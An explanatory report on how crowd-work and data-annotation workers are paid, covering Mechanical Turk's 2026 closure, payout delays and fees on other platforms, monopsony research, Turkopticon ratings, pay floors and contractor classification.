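When Mechanical Turk closed, some workers still had tasks waiting for approval or money in their balances. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) set out what would happen next:

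| Date | What it meant for workers |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | Last day to submit a task |
| 30 October 2026 | Last day for requesters to approve or reject work, or to pay a bonus |
| 30 November 2026 | Last day to confirm payment details on the site |
| 28 January 2027 | Last day that transaction records are available |

Amazon promised to pay workers for all approved tasks on their existing payment schedules. Workers who had never set a schedule had to choose one in their account settings. The terms offered no new payment methods, so workers who had been paid only in gift cards presumably received their final earnings that way too.

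The deadline for payment details was originally 30 October, the same day as the last approvals and bonuses. A worker who received an unexpected bonus that evening would have had only hours to check where the money was going. Amazon extended the deadline to 30 November but did not update the page until 12 November, so for nearly two weeks the page showed a deadline that had already passed.

Workers who also missed the November date may still be able to get their money, since Amazon tells them to contact customer service. They are most likely to be people who stopped using the site, perhaps years earlier, and left a few dollars behind. Some may be unable to sign in, because Amazon had a policy of suspending inactive accounts to prevent takeovers. Amazon's closure terms do not mention money in suspended accounts, whether the suspension was for fraud, for inactivity or by mistake.

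Amazon says it will still send tax documents by the usual deadlines, but the transaction records will disappear on 28 January, more than two months before American tax returns are due. Workers who want to check a tax form against their earnings, or dispute a missing payment, will need to download the records before then.

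## How do other annotation platforms pay out?

Most other annotation platforms pay in money, so workers who moved to them from Mechanical Turk rarely need to sell gift cards. But their pay may go through a vendor, a payment company and a bank before they can spend it, and each of these can delay it or charge a fee.

### Earning $58.76 a month in Egypt

The most detailed evidence comes from *Data Work in Egypt*, by Myriam Raymond and colleagues at DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work. They posted an Arabic questionnaire as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker between May and September 2024, and 639 people completed it. In early 2025 they also held four online focus groups about payment, with 11 workers in all.

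Respondents earned an average of $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the Egyptian average of $1.01. But they worked only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so their platform income averaged $58.76 a month, or 40% of the minimum wage. At that hourly rate, a worker would need about 28 hours a week to earn the minimum wage, if that much work was available. Nearly half had another job, yet three-quarters said they depended on the platforms to pay their bills.

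The researchers compare the $1.22 with $4.43 an hour, which they cite from the ILO's 2017 survey as the figure for developing countries. The comparison is unfair because $4.43 was the average for all countries and counted only paid hours. The $1.22 probably includes at least some unpaid time, since dividing the Egyptians' monthly income by their hours on the platforms gives about $1.10.

Few workers earned close to the average. Almost half had made less than $30 in the previous month, while 4% had made more than $300. Individual incomes also varied greatly from month to month. The researchers measured this over three months:

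volatility = standard deviation of monthly earnings ÷ average monthly earnings

Someone who earned $55, $60 and $65 over three months has a volatility below 10%, which the researchers class as very stable. Someone who earned $60 in one month and nothing in the other two is well above 100%. This extreme bracket was the largest of the five, but its size may be overstated. The calculation treats missing months as zero, so a worker who had joined the month before would count as extremely volatile even if their work was steady, and most respondents had used the platforms for less than seven months.

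### From UHRS to a post office card

More respondents had used UHRS, Microsoft's microtask system, than any other platform. One man in the focus groups, whom the researchers call F2MS3, had his UHRS earnings sent to Clickworker, then to PayPal, and finally to a card from the Egyptian post office.

Clickworker adds a week's UHRS earnings to the worker's balance early the following week, but holds them for 39 days. During this time UHRS can check the work and reject anything it considers fraudulent, and Clickworker deducts the money. Clickworker then pays out on a weekly schedule that starts on Wednesdays. For work done in the second week of January 2026, the payment would go roughly as follows:

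| Date | What happens | What can reduce the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 4–10 January | The worker does tasks on UHRS | |
| 12–13 January | Clickworker credits the earnings and holds them | UHRS rejects some of the work |
| 18–23 February | Clickworker sends the money to PayPal | PayPal converts it from euros |
| Start of March | The money reaches the card | Card fees and conversion to Egyptian pounds |

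The last step adds a wait because F2MS3 could get money from PayPal to his card only at the beginning of each month. In this example, the money reaches his card about seven weeks after he finishes the work. Earnings from the following week might not reach PayPal until 2 March, and if they missed that month's transfer, he would wait until April, more than ten weeks after the work. These dates could be a week earlier or later because Clickworker's descriptions of the hold are not quite consistent.

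F2MS3 used the post office because the banks he contacted said they no longer dealt with PayPal. The card cost 120 Egyptian pounds, plus about 15 pounds every three months. At the study's exchange rate, the initial charge is about $2.50, or two hours' work at the average wage. This is a small cost for someone earning $58.76 a month, but a large share of respondents had earned less than $10 in three months.

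Currency conversion may cost more than the card. PayPal includes a fee in the exchange rate it uses for payouts, and its merchant fee table lists 4% for many currencies. If Egyptian workers paid that rate, they would lose $2.35 of the $58.76 they earn in an average month. A second conversion at the same rate, from dollars to Egyptian pounds, would take another $2.26.

The exchange rate can also change while Clickworker holds the money. Clickworker pays in euros, so a worker in Egypt receives more Egyptian pounds if the pound falls against the euro and fewer if it rises. A worker with rent due in pounds cannot know weeks ahead exactly how much will arrive.

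In the survey, 120 respondents said they had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer money that platforms owed them. That is between 13% and 19% of the sample, depending on whether it includes people who only partly completed the questionnaire. An intermediary with a foreign account could presumably receive dollars and pay the worker in pounds, but the worker would have little protection if the intermediary kept the money.

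Raymond and Rizk's *Regulating Digital Platform Payments*, which appears to use the same survey, reports that more than half of the workers surveyed had at least one payment delayed or refused, and that many did not know why. The figure combines late transfers with refusals to pay, so it cannot show how often the platform was at fault. It may also be too low, since the researchers recruited through the platforms and would have missed people who quit because they could not get their money.

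### Minimums, waits and countries

F2MS3's route was unusually long, but other platforms have their own minimums and waiting periods. Connect, a platform run by CloudResearch, the firm behind some of the Mechanical Turk pay research, lets people withdraw money once a day. According to Prolific's *I'm having issues cashing out*, new workers must wait 72 hours between their first four withdrawals and can then withdraw once a day. Managed platforms usually pay on a fixed schedule. Outlier and Alignerr pay weekly, while CrowdGen, which belongs to the Australian annotation company Appen, promises in *Choose how you get paid* to pay each month's earnings by the 14th of the next month.

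| Platform | Minimum withdrawal | When workers are paid | Method and currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickworker | €10 by PayPal, €20 or $20 by Payoneer | Weekly for most methods, after any hold | PayPal, Payoneer or bank transfer, depending on country |
| Connect | $5 by PayPal, $25 by bank | On request, once a day | PayPal or bank transfer, in dollars |
| Prolific | £6 or $6 | On request, every 72 hours and later daily | PayPal only, in pounds or dollars |
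| Outlier | Not given | Every Tuesday | PayPal, AirTM or US bank transfer |
| CrowdGen | Not given | By the 14th of the next month | A method the worker sets up on the site |
| Alignerr | Not given | Weekly | One payment company per country |

A minimum payout delays payment most for the workers who earn the least. At the average Egyptian wage, a worker needs more than eight hours to reach Clickworker's €10 minimum, and someone who earns $3 a month would wait more than three months. Connect also limits each PayPal withdrawal to $100 and each bank transfer to $250, so a worker with $450 would need five days to withdraw it through PayPal.

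On CrowdGen, how long workers wait for pay depends on when in the month they do the work. Pay for tasks done on 1 January could arrive on 14 February, 44 days later, while pay for tasks done on 31 January would take 14 days.

Prolific pays out relatively quickly, but it accepts workers from only 36 countries, most of them wealthy, and Egypt is not among them. Workers cannot withdraw money while outside their listed country of residence. Changing a PayPal address restarts the 72-hour wait, even if the worker changes it back.

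Clickworker operates in more countries, but the available payment methods vary. It warns workers who cannot use any of the options in their account that "unfortunately, we cannot pay you". Clickworker says the earnings stay in the balance until the worker meets the conditions, but workers in countries with no suitable bank or PayPal service may be unable to withdraw them.

Alignerr chooses the payment company for each country and does not let workers switch, but they can use another person's bank account at their own risk. That could help a worker who has no suitable account but whose relative does. Prolific requires the PayPal account to be in the worker's own name.

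### What happens to the balance when an account closes?

Prolific gives suspended workers more access to their earnings than Amazon did on Mechanical Turk. According to Prolific's *Why is my participant account on hold?*, suspended workers can withdraw everything they have already earned, even if it is below the usual minimum. They can also withdraw the pay for unreviewed work once a researcher approves it. Like Amazon, Prolific does not tell workers exactly why it suspended them. They can still withdraw their money during an appeal, which can take four weeks or longer.

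This policy weakens the argument that a platform must freeze earnings to investigate fraud. Prolific will sometimes let a cheat withdraw money, but researchers can still reject fraudulent work they have not yet approved. The amounts at risk are also small if workers withdraw regularly.

Workers who close their own accounts keep their earnings too. Prolific's *How do I close my account?* explains that staff will remove the minimum on request, and that the site approves any unreviewed work after 22 days. But under Prolific's *Data Deletion Notice FAQ*, the company deletes inactive accounts after 14 months, and the worker forfeits any balance, including pay for work awaiting approval. Prolific emails a warning two months before, but the worker may no longer check that address.

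Outlier's rules seem less favourable to workers. DeleteMe, a company that sells online privacy services, reports in *Is Outlier AI a scam?* that Outlier's terms allow it to withhold or delay payment while it investigates possible violations. DeleteMe found no clear appeals process for workers whom Outlier decides not to pay.

In the Coworker.org petition *Stop Outlier AI & Scale AI from withholding earned wages from contractors*, workers allege that Outlier closed hundreds of accounts without explanation and kept the balances. The petition is weak evidence of how often this happens, because its organisers had an interest in making the problem seem widespread and Outlier may have had good reasons for some closures. The Indian worker whom Outlier suspended over an unspecified breach gave AlgorithmWatch one detailed example, saying that Outlier had still not paid the first $5 or so after a week,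 but that they had kept working.

Outlier's *A better way to pay* gives a more favourable picture. The company acknowledges "common payment delays" and says it has changed its system to reduce them. It also says that over 12 weeks it resolved 96% of questions about pay within 10 days. This is encouraging, but Outlier does not give the number of questions or explain what "resolved" means. If 10,000 workers had asked, 400 would still have waited longer than 10 days, and a question might count as resolved even if the worker was told they would not be paid.

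### Appen's missing payments

Appen's move to CrowdGen in September 2024 is the clearest case of a platform causing late payments. Appen said in its *Payments update* that problems transferring payment data had delayed many workers' pay. Its attempts to fix these problems then made the new site show wrong amounts, so workers could not rely on it to check what they were owed.

CrowdGen told workers that it had processed two-thirds of payments and would process more every day until all were done. This is consistent with *Contractors training Amazon, Meta and Microsoft's AI systems left without pay* (Taylor, 2024), which reports that nearly a third of Appen's contractors were not paid on time. Appen had about a million registered contractors, but many were probably inactive, so the number affected may have been far below 300,000.

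Appen later said it had fixed the problem. Capital Brief's *Appen says it fixed its payment fiasco* reports that, weeks after the failure, contractors said they were still waiting for their September pay, and some expected October's to be late as well. Appen might have repaired the software but still had individual errors to correct.

Appen had made payment mistakes before. People Matters summarises an earlier ABC report in which a contractor showed journalists that his June invoice, for hundreds of hours of work, was missing from Appen's site. An Appen spokesperson admitted to invoice problems on one project and said the company had dealt with them.

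In another dispute, Appen denied locking a worker out of their account for speaking to investigators. In its reply to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenyan data labellers make modern slavery allegations against AI company Appen*, the company cited records of the worker logging in between September 2024 and February 2025. If accurate, these records are good evidence against a permanent lockout, but they cannot show whether the worker was paid correctly or on time.

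### Banks, sanctions and currency controls

A payment processor can delay payouts even when the platform has the money ready. In early April 2023, PayPal froze CloudResearch's account without warning, and people on Connect could not withdraw their earnings for 10 days. CloudResearch's *Keep an eye out for these updates to Connect!* (2023) says that PayPal reversed the freeze after extensive work by CloudResearch's staff, who also began testing bank transfers. The freeze would have affected fewer people if CloudResearch had offered bank transfers earlier. Prolific still takes the same risk by paying almost everyone through PayPal.

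Responsibility is also shared in F2MS3's case. Clickworker and UHRS were responsible for the 39-day hold and could shorten it by checking work faster. They did not cause Egyptian banks to stop dealing with PayPal, but Clickworker could reduce the harm by offering a payout method that works with those banks.

Currency controls may help explain why some Egyptians turned to intermediaries in the Emirates. Before Egypt let its currency fall sharply in March 2024, dollars were worth much more on the black market than at a bank. A worker paid at the official rate could lose a large part of their earnings even if the platform paid in full and on time. The survey began two months after the change, so some respondents may have described arrangements they made before it.

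Sanctions can prevent people from working on a platform at all. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* prohibit anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria or Ukraine from using Scale AI's platforms, citing US export restrictions. But the broad US embargo on Ukraine has applied only to regions under Russian occupation, so excluding the whole country looks like Scale AI's own choice.

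## Why does competition not raise pay, and do ratings or pay floors help?

Tasks paying $1 or $2 an hour found workers on Mechanical Turk for years, even though thousands of requesters posted tasks there and workers could switch between them with a click. Economists' main explanation is that workers responded very little to differences in pay, so a requester who offered 5 cents for work that others bought at 10 would lose few workers and have little reason to offer more.

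### Monopsony power

A buyer of labour has monopsony power if it can pay less without losing many workers. The word originally meant a single buyer, but as Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) explain in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, an employer can have this power even when there are many others. They measure it by how strongly the supply of workers to one employer responds to that employer's pay:

elasticity (e) = percentage change in workers ÷ percentage change in pay

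An employer that cuts pay by 1% loses about 10% of its workers if e is 10, but only 0.1% if e is 0.1.

A requester facing a low elasticity has little reason to pay well. Suppose an answer is worth v dollars to the requester, who pays w dollars for it. Raising w by 1% adds 1% to the cost of every answer the requester was already getting. In return, the requester gets e% more answers and keeps v − w on each. Pay is at its most profitable level when the cost equals the gain, which happens when w = e × (v − w). Rearranging this gives the standard formula, where the marginal product is v, the value of one more answer:

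wage ÷ marginal product = e ÷ (1 + e)

Take a requester who values each answer at $1 and gets 1,000 answers by paying 50 cents. With an elasticity of 0.1, other prices would work out like this:

| Pay per answer | Answers received | Total paid to workers | Left for the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 25 cents | 933 | $233 | $700 |
| 9 cents | 842 | $76 | $767 |
| 1 cent | 676 | $7 | $669 |

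A requester who halves the pay loses only 7% of the answers and ends up $200 better off. The most profitable price is 9 cents an answer, or 9% of what the answer is worth.

### How economists measured the response to pay

The 0.1 comes from *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018), which estimated the elasticity on Mechanical Turk in two ways. It first used records of about 645,000 batches of HITs posted between 2014 and 2017, showing how long each batch stayed on the site before workers had taken all of it. If workers care about pay, better-paid batches should disappear sooner.

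In the raw data, better-paid batches tended to stay up longer, presumably because better-paid tasks were often harder. To allow for this, Dube and colleagues trained software to predict each batch's pay and duration from its description, size, time limit and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared sooner than predicted, but only slightly. An extra 10% in pay went with about 0.8% less time on the site.

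This method can give a wrong estimate if the software misses something that makes a task attractive. Also, the records from 2016 on came from snapshots taken 10 or 30 minutes apart, which could miss batches that workers finished very quickly. If many of those batches were well paid, the true elasticity would be higher than the estimate.

Experiments avoid most of these problems, because the researcher sets the pay at random. Dube and colleagues reanalysed five of them. In one, researchers divided 1,800 workers into three groups of 600 and offered them 3, 4 or 5 cents to classify an Amazon review as positive or negative. Each group's task appeared among the ordinary HITs on the site, and only that group could see it. At 3 cents, 357 workers accepted, and at 5 cents, 371 did, so raising the pay by two-thirds brought in only 4% more workers.

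In another experiment, the task was to think of uses for a brick. About 52% of workers accepted when it paid nothing, 58% when it paid 5 cents and 69% when it paid 25 cents. Everyone offered the task had already done a short survey and asked to hear about future work, so they may have been unusually willing to accept.

The average elasticity across the five experiments was 0.14, and the version of the paper published in 2020 summarises all the estimates as around 0.1. Hobbyists are unlikely to explain the result. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, by Dube, Manning and Naidu, found elasticities of 0.14 to 0.21 among people who used the site for more than ten hours a week and mainly for money. Those estimates come from two experiments, one of the five and a new one from 2022.

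These numbers are very low. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies of many kinds of labour market and found a median elasticity of 1.9, which would put wages at about 66% of marginal product. The estimates for Mechanical Turk and for nurses at a group of American hospitals were among the lowest.

### Did requesters use all of this power?

Under the formula, pay is 9% of the work's value to the requester at an elasticity of 0.1, and 12% at 0.14. Dube and colleagues, using a fuller model, put it at less than 20%. But these figures are based on the assumption that requesters set the most profitable price they could, and nobody measured what a label was worth to the requester who bought it. Low pay on the site is consistent with requesters keeping most of the value, but it could also mean that many tasks weren't worth much.

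Real requesters probably did not calculate so carefully. Between 2014 and 2016 the most common reward was 30 cents, followed by 5, 50 and 10 cents. A requester who picks 30 cents because it is a round number has not calculated the most profitable price and may be paying more than necessary. Dube, Manning and Naidu point out that requesters with monopsony power lose little profit from such mistakes. In the example above, a requester who pays 25 cents instead of 9 nearly triples the workers' pay per answer and gives up only 9% of the possible gain.

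Some requesters, particularly academics, may also have wanted to pay fairly, and others needed the work done fast. The experiments measured whether people accepted one small task on one occasion. Caldwell and colleagues suggest that short time horizons are one reason experiments tend to give low elasticities. A requester who paid badly for a year might lose many more workers than one who did so for an afternoon, because workers would tell each other.

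Suresh Naidu, who worked on all of this research, said in Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (2018) that there was evidence of requesters using their power. He is probably right that they used some of it, but the 9% figure is best read as the lowest share they could profitably have paid, given the elasticity, and they probably paid more.

### Why didn't workers move to better-paid tasks?

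Workers could see what a task paid but not how long it would take, so two 10-cent tasks looked the same in the list of HITs even if one paid six times as much per hour. A requester who raised the price from 10 cents to 12 would therefore have attracted few extra workers.

Search costs are the time and effort it takes to find a better job. Naidu described Mechanical Turk's search tools as crude and noted that workers could not sort tasks by real wage. They had to ask on outside forums where the good ones were. Dube and colleagues' software predicted how quickly workers would take up each batch of tasks, which is a sign of how attractive it was. As a simple improvement, they suggest that the site could have used such predictions to adjust the rewards it listed. Amazon had all the data it needed to do this.

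Amazon may have had little reason to build a better search tool. Naidu argues that platforms tend to favour employers because employers are harder to find than workers. If a better tool had raised wages, Amazon would have earned more from its percentage fee on each task, but some requesters might have left.

The concentration of tasks among a few requesters also weakened competition. About 10% of requesters posted 98% or more of the tasks, so a worker who rejected the largest requesters had far fewer tasks to choose from. Workers' different tastes weakened competition too. Someone who enjoys tagging photographs and hates transcription will not switch to transcription for an extra cent, and a requester can take advantage of that without knowing who the person is.

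The supply of workers was also enormous, since anyone with a computer and an accepted account could join. This problem is separate from monopsony, because even if workers could compare hourly pay perfectly, wages would stay low if enough people were willing to work for very little. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) cites a 2010 estimate that the median wage at which people would accept work on the site was $1.38 an hour.

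The best figures on oversupply come from a freelancing site where workers bid for jobs. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, by Stanton and Thomas, reports that in an average month between 2008 and 2010, about 16,600 people applied for about 5,600 hourly jobs and only 1,100 were hired. These jobs included programming and design, so the figures do not describe microtasks, but microtask work was, if anything, easier to enter.

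Workers can refuse a bad offer more easily if they have a better one. The Egyptian platform workers surveyed in 2024 earned very little, but still slightly more per hour than the local average. An American who had to stay at home because of illness or a child's needs might have had no other job available. A requester could attract either of them without matching American office wages.

### The case that workers choose this work

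Many people chose to do tasks on Mechanical Turk in spare time when they could not easily have found other paid work. CloudResearch's 2019 survey found that over half thought of it as paid leisure. This may partly explain the low elasticity, because people who enjoy a task will do it for almost any pay. On this view, someone who earns $3 an hour while watching television is better off than before, and a rule that removed the task would not help them.

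Stanton and Thomas give the most detailed version of this argument. They estimated each side's surplus, meaning the difference between what people got from a deal and the least they would have accepted. Workers gained about $1.97 per hour worked and buyers $2.27, so workers received 46% of the total. Workers could ask for about 28% more than their estimated costs and still get hired, because buyers looked at only 18 applicants on average and did not see them as interchangeable.

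However, the $1.97 leaves out the time spent on unsuccessful applications. When Stanton and Thomas assumed that each application took five minutes, workers' total surplus over 30 months fell from $4.52 million to $2.05 million. Buyers' total surplus fell to $1.97 million once their search costs were subtracted, so the two sides still shared the gains almost equally.

This is good evidence that online work does not have to leave workers with almost nothing, but it is weaker evidence about annotation. On the site Stanton and Thomas studied, workers proposed their own wages and the platform guaranteed payment for the hours they billed, whereas on Mechanical Turk the requester set the price and could refuse to pay. Stanton and Thomas acknowledge that microtask sites differ meaningfully.

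Free choice also does not show that the price is fair. If a worker would accept 5 cents for an answer worth 50 cents to the requester, both gain at any price in between. A worker who accepts 6 cents prefers it to nothing, but the requester could have paid 30 and still gained. Workers also often do not know what a task will pay per hour, so they cannot make an informed choice.

### Would a pay floor reduce the amount of work?

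A pay floor above the going wage reduces employment in a competitive market, but under monopsony it can increase employment. If a platform in the earlier example required at least 25 cents per answer, the requester would have to raise pay from 9 cents to 25. The requester would still gain 75 cents on each answer, so it would want as many as possible. More workers would accept, and the number of answers would rise from 842 to 933.

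But a requester who valued an answer at only 20 cents would withdraw the task. At an elasticity of 0.1, that requester's most profitable price would have been about 2 cents, so workers would lose some very badly paid work. The overall effect depends on how many tasks are worth more than the floor, which is unknown.

The main experiment on pay floors took place on a site for longer jobs. In Horton's *Price Floors and Employer Preferences* (2025), an online labour market randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to job postings. The experiment covered 160,000 postings, with minimums of $0, $2, $3 and $4, according to *RCTs and the minimum wage* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The site enforced the minimum by blocking lower bids. An earlier post there, *The Minimum Wage in an Online Job Market* (2018), compares the market to Upwork, where clients hire people for programming,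 data entry and transcription, typically for a week or two.

Workers hired under the higher minimums earned substantially more per hour, but fewer employers hired anyone and hours worked fell by a lot. Horton attributes part of this fall to employers choosing more productive workers, who finished sooner. That is a better outcome than employers abandoning their projects, but less productive workers lost jobs to others.

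After the experiment, the site introduced a minimum wage for everyone. Employers continued to prefer more productive workers, and Horton found a large drop in the kinds of job postings the minimum affected. An experiment on existing postings would not have detected much of this drop, because those employers had already decided to advertise.

Stanton and Thomas reached a similar conclusion by simulation. In their model, a 10% tax on buyers reduced job postings and hiring, and left workers worse off even when they received the tax revenue. They also cite a survey in which only 15% of buyers would have hired someone locally without the platform, so most of the lost jobs would not reappear elsewhere. In *Who really benefits from the online gig economy?* (2025), Thomas adds that employment rules would not help people who cannot find work.

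These are serious objections to a high floor, but a tax is not the same as a minimum wage, and neither study covered microtasks. Many workers might also accept fewer hours at better pay. On a marketplace like Mechanical Turk, where workers responded so little to pay, a modest floor would probably have raised earnings without removing much valuable work. A floor at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would have been a much bigger change. Image transcription paid a median of $1.13 an hour in Hara and colleagues' logs, so pay would have had to rise more than sixfold, and requesters would probably have stopped posting some of those tasks.

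### Turkopticon's ratings

Workers rated requesters themselves instead of waiting for Amazon to improve the search tools. They used a browser plugin called Turkopticon, which later became the workers' group that helped people with suspended accounts. Next to each requester's name, the plugin showed scores from one to five for how well they communicated, how generously they paid, how fair they were and how promptly they approved work. Workers could click through to read full reviews.

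By November 2013, 8,734 workers had written 105,909 reviews of 23,031 requesters on Turkopticon. This is surprising because a worker who found a good requester had a reason to keep quiet, since each batch had a limited number of tasks and a favourable review sent other people to take them. Volunteers ran the site and could not check most of what people wrote. Silberman and Irani, who ran Turkopticon, discuss problems such as harassment and requesters reviewing themselves in *Operating an employer reputation system*.

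Benson and colleagues tested whether the ratings made any difference to requesters. They created 36 requester accounts with ordinary names. On Turkopticon, they gave 12 accounts good reviews and another 12 bad reviews, all copied from real reviews of other requesters, and left the remaining 12 without any. The accounts took turns posting for an hour at a time over three days. All offered 20 cents for the same task, listing the alcoholic drinks on a shopping receipt.

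In the preferred analysis, requesters with good reviews received work 84% faster than those with bad reviews, and requesters with no reviews received it 36% faster than those with bad reviews. The quality of the work was about the same across the three groups. On the third afternoon, a worker noticed the pattern and, suspecting fraud, posted a list of the 24 reviewed accounts on Reddit. The researchers then explained themselves and promised to pay everyone. The preferred analysis leaves out the last 12 hours, but this did not change the basic result.

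Benson and colleagues estimate that a requester with no reviews would have had to offer 37 cents, and one with bad reviews 59 cents, to get work as quickly as a well-reviewed requester paying 20 cents. They used an elasticity of 0.43 from an older study, and the difference would be far larger with an elasticity of 0.1. Workers hardly responded to a higher price but responded strongly to a good reputation, which suggests that they cared about their earnings but doubted that the posted price was a good guide to what they would earn.

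### Did the ratings lead workers to better pay?

A second experiment tested whether the reviews were accurate. One research assistant picked tasks from requesters with good, bad or no ratings, and another did nearly 600 of them without knowing the requesters' ratings.

| Requester's ratings | Average price per task | Rejected | Days until a decision | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.28 | 1.3% | 1.7 | $2.83 |
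| None | $0.16 | 4.3% | 2.3 | $1.96 |
| Bad | $0.28 | 7.1% | 3.7 | $1.99 |

Requesters with good ratings offered almost the same price per task as those with bad ratings, but paid about 40% more per hour. Roughly 80% of the difference came from shorter tasks and 20% from fewer rejections. Amazon's list did not show workers how long tasks took or how often requesters rejected work, so the ratings gave them useful information. However, one assistant did all the tasks, and an experienced worker might have been faster on all of them.

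The 40% is what one worker could gain by choosing better requesters, not how much Turkopticon raised pay across the site. If everyone had followed the ratings, the good tasks would have run out sooner and some workers would have gone back to the bad ones. Average pay would have risen only if bad requesters had improved or left, or if good ones had posted more tasks.

Bad requesters still seem to have been able to get work done. When Benson and colleagues asked 100 workers how they judged unfamiliar requesters, 55 mentioned Turkopticon, so the other 45 may not have used it. The researchers also studied seven Turkopticon outages, which lasted about ten and a half hours on average. During the outages, badly rated requesters got work done at much the same rate as before, presumably because their workers had never looked at the ratings. Workers left well-rated but little-known requesters for well-rated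 ones they already knew.

Turkopticon therefore helped honest new requesters most, since they could use it to show that they paid properly. Requesters who treated workers badly mainly had to wait longer for their work to be done, and they could avoid that by opening a new account. Good ratings could even let a requester pay less and still get work done on time, at least until workers gave them lower ratings for generosity.

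This kind of rating is also hard to apply to managed platforms, where workers often do not know who the client is. Workers can still use reviews to avoid a whole platform, but not to find a better client within it.

### Voluntary minimum pay

A requester who wants to pay a minimum hourly wage has to know how long the task takes. Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein built a tool for this, described in *Fair Work* (2019). A requester added one line of code to a Mechanical Turk task. The tool then asked workers how long they had spent, combined their answers and paid everyone a bonus if the original price was too low.

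Suppose a task pays 50 cents, workers report that it usually takes six minutes, and the requester has chosen a minimum of $15 an hour. The task should then pay $1.50, so each worker gets a $1 bonus. Someone who needs nine minutes still earns only $10 an hour, because the tool bases the bonus on the typical time. Unpaid searching lowers the wage further. If a third of a worker's time is unpaid, as Toxtli and colleagues measured, $15 per paid hour comes to about $10 per hour spent.

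Workers could exaggerate their times to get a bigger bonus, but Whiting and colleagues found that the reported times were close to those they observed, and that the tool set pay more accurately than requesters did by themselves. These measurements cover only the tool's accuracy. The harder problem is getting requesters to install it, since those who pay least have the least interest in doing so.

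Most other efforts have been rules whose effect on pay hasn't been measured. Workers used Dynamo, a Stanford project for organising people on Mechanical Turk, to write guidelines asking academic requesters to pay fairly, identify themselves and give honest time estimates. Academics could sign the guidelines publicly, but a signature doesn't show whether the signer paid more than before. Some universities have set minimum rates for online research, and Dube and colleagues mention that the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science, did the same for crowdsourced work.

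Academic pay minimums are easier to enforce than a public pledge, because a university can refuse ethical approval and a funder can withhold money. But they mainly cover academic studies, and surveys already paid several times as much per hour as transcription in Hara and colleagues' logs. The minimums therefore do little for people who transcribe receipts for companies.

A platform can set a minimum rate for all its clients. Prolific has done this for years, most recently requiring at least £6 or $8 an hour. This is stronger than a guideline because clients who will not pay the minimum cannot recruit on the platform. Its effect on total earnings is less clear. In the ILO's 2017 survey, Prolific's workers earned less per paid hour than Americans on Mechanical Turk, which had no hourly minimum. The two groups lived in different countries and did different tasks, so this does not show that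 the minimum failed. Measuring its effect would require comparing pay and the number of studies before and after Prolific introduced or raised it.

Companies can also drop a voluntary minimum when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did in 2024 with its $15 rule for vendors.

The Oxford project Fairwork tries to put pressure on the platforms themselves by scoring them out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. One of the points for pay requires evidence that workers earn at least their local minimum wage. Platforms sometimes change their policies to gain points, but a better contract or appeals process does not necessarily raise earnings, and a higher score is not a measurement of wages. Rahman and Sultana found in their review that few of the audits, transparency reports and outside checks researchers had proposed for platforms were in use.

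A low score costs a platform money only if workers or clients go elsewhere because of it. Turkopticon showed its scores beside the task while workers were deciding whether to accept it, yet many workers did not use them. Fairwork publishes its scores on a separate website, where a client choosing an annotation supplier may never see them.

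## Are annotation workers employees or contractors?

The minimum rates that Prolific, universities and funders have set are voluntary. Governments also set minimum wages, but these generally protect only employees, and most crowd-work platforms treat annotators as independent contractors, meaning people in business for themselves. Misclassification is the legal term for treating someone as a contractor when the law counts them as an employee.

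Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's participation agreement, people did tasks "as an independent contractor and not as an employee". They accepted that they would get no vacation pay, sick leave or company insurance, and no workers' compensation if the work injured them. Requesters promised not to engage anyone in a way that might jeopardise this status.

Someone who agreed to be a contractor under a contract like this may still be an employee, because American courts and officials look at how people actually work.

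### What depends on the answer

Under the Fair Labor Standards Act (FLSA), the main federal wage law, employers must pay employees at least $7.25 an hour, and one and a half times their normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week. Contractors have neither right, and companies do not have to cover them with unemployment or workers' compensation insurance, as JD Supra's *Worker Classification in Focus* explains. Contractors also pay both halves of the taxes for Social Security and Medicare, about 15% of net earnings, while employees pay 7.65% of wages. Overtime probably matters least to annotators, since few get 40 paid hours a week.

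State law can give employees much more than federal law does. California requires employers to provide meal and rest breaks and to reimburse business expenses, which for an annotator might include part of an internet bill. It also has a higher minimum wage and a stricter rule about unpaid time.

If a platform pays a Californian $25 an hour for five hours of tasks but nothing for five hours of training and reading instructions, the worker averages $12.50 an hour. Courts applying the federal minimum wage usually average pay over the week, so $12.50 is enough. California requires at least the minimum wage for every hour. At the state's 2024 rate of $16, the platform would owe an employee another $80 for the five unpaid hours, before any overtime, but would owe a contractor nothing more.

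Federal regulations also require employers to pay employees the minimum wage in cash or an equivalent, such as a cheque that a bank will honour in full. Scrip, tokens and coupons do not count. An Amazon gift card is much like scrip, so an employer who paid the minimum wage in gift cards would very probably break this rule.

The rule would have done little for the Mechanical Turk workers who needed it. Those who could be paid only in gift cards mostly lived abroad, and the FLSA does not cover work done in foreign countries. Amazon's agreement also required non-US workers to do all their tasks outside the United States.

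### The federal test in late 2026

Federal law distinguishes people who are in business for themselves from people who depend economically on a company for work. The Department of Labor has repeatedly changed its test for telling them apart. Its 2021 rule gave most weight to two factors. In 2024 the department replaced that rule with one that listed six factors, and told employers to consider them together without treating any as more important than the others.

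On 1 May 2025 the department told its investigators to stop using the six-factor analysis. The 2024 rule was not rescinded, but investigators went back to a 2008 fact sheet, according to HRMorning, a site for personnel managers. On 19 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) announced a final rule much like the 2021 rule. It takes effect on 22 January 2027.

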